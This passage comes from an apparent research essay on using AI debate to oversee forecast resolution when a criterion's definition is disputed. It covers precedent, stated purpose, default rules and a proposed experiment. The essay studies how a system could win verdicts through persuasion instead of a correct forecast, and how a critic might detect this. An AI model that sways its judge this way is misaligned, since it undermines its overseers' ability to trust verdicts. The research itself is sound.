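Mathematics has disputes about definitions too. One of Kenton and colleagues' problems asked when three expressions form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous term multiplied by a fixed ratio. One of the solver's answers produced the sequence −2, 0, 0. This fits the definition if the ratio can be zero, but some textbooks don't allow zero terms. The critic missed this objection and made a muddled complaint about how the solver had handled a different case. The judge rejected the complaint and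 accepted the answer, which matched the key. A critic that truthfully quoted one of the stricter textbooks would have given the judge a harder decision.

An opponent might still make the result fairer. If the advocates are equally skilled, their persuasion may roughly cancel out, and the judge would then rely on their ordinary reading of the word. That reading may be wrong, but the system under evaluation would no longer be the only one trying to change it. The evaluator could also hold the debate twice, reversing the speaking order. If the last speaker wins both times, the criteria probably did not decide the verdict.

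Irving and colleagues also recommend rewarding debaters for admitting that a question has no clear answer, provided that they can defend the admission against an opponent. They acknowledge that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain.

### Giving the definition an end point

Supporters of debate can reply that the last branch has no end point only because nobody specified one. Precedent is one way to do so. If the criteria make an earlier ruling on the same outfit binding, the debaters can check whether there was a ruling and whether the clothes are the same, without having to agree on what a suit is. The criteria would also have to specify whether new headlines make it a different case.

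A written statement of purpose could similarly settle the matter. If the contract's stated purpose from the start had been to track whether Zelenskyy had returned to peacetime dress, an outfit he wore during the war would have been a weak basis for a Yes.

A default rule can resolve ambiguity that remains after the debate. If the default is No and both readings of "suit" are still reasonable, the Yes side has failed to establish its claim. The judge only has to decide whether the No side's reading is reasonable, which is easier than choosing the better definition, although a judge could still accept a far-fetched reading.

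These three aids can also conflict. A precedent may support Yes when the stated purpose supports No, so the evaluator has to rank the aids before the debate. More of the argument would then be about an earlier resolver's decision or the wording of the criteria. An opponent can expose false claims about those, but would be relying on rules that somebody wrote in advance.

The hospital plan would be harder to handle this way, because deciding how much credit it deserves means weighing several kinds of evidence together. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They are confident in this method only when the considerations combine simply, for example by addition. The effects of the plan and the new nurses may not simply add up if the nurses saved more time because they were following the plan.

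### An experiment with a missing sentence

Researchers could test whether debate works for disputes about definitions by writing questions about past events in which one sentence of the criteria decides the answer. For the suit question, that sentence would say whether a suit needs a tie. Each question would have three versions: one with the sentence, one without it, and one that replaces it with a ranked set of precedents, a stated purpose and a default. A separate group of questions would involve only disputes about facts.

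The researchers would then give a system a confident forecast of Yes or No, chosen at random, and train it to argue for the matching verdict before a fixed judge. One group of systems would argue alone, and another would face a critic that trains alongside them. The researchers would use the correct verdicts only to measure results, not to train the systems. They should also vary the length of the critiques and who speaks last, since those may be why the two mathematics experiments turned out so differently.

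Questions that are about facts or include the deciding sentence have a correct verdict, so the researchers can track MCC. If MCC stays steady with a critic and falls without one, Google DeepMind's result in mathematics also holds for resolving forecasts. The third version also has a correct verdict if the ranked rules are clear enough, so it tests the reply about precedent, purpose and defaults.

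The version without the sentence needs a different measure, because neither verdict is clearly correct. Each system should argue for Yes in one debate and No in another on the same question. If its arguments make no difference, the judge gives the same verdict both times, and the system wins exactly half its debates. If it wins 70%, it must have won from both sides on at least 40% of the questions, and its score on those questions would depend on its advocacy, not its forecast. A critic that brought the win rate close to 50% would be useful even where it had no falsehood to expose.

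For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton instead suggest training with a small judge and measuring the results with a more powerful one. This would let researchers use real disputes, including the one about the suit. It would work well for catching invented quotations and misread articles. On the meaning of "suit", though, the more powerful judge's verdict would be only an opinion, and the smaller judge might agree with it because the two models learned from similar text.
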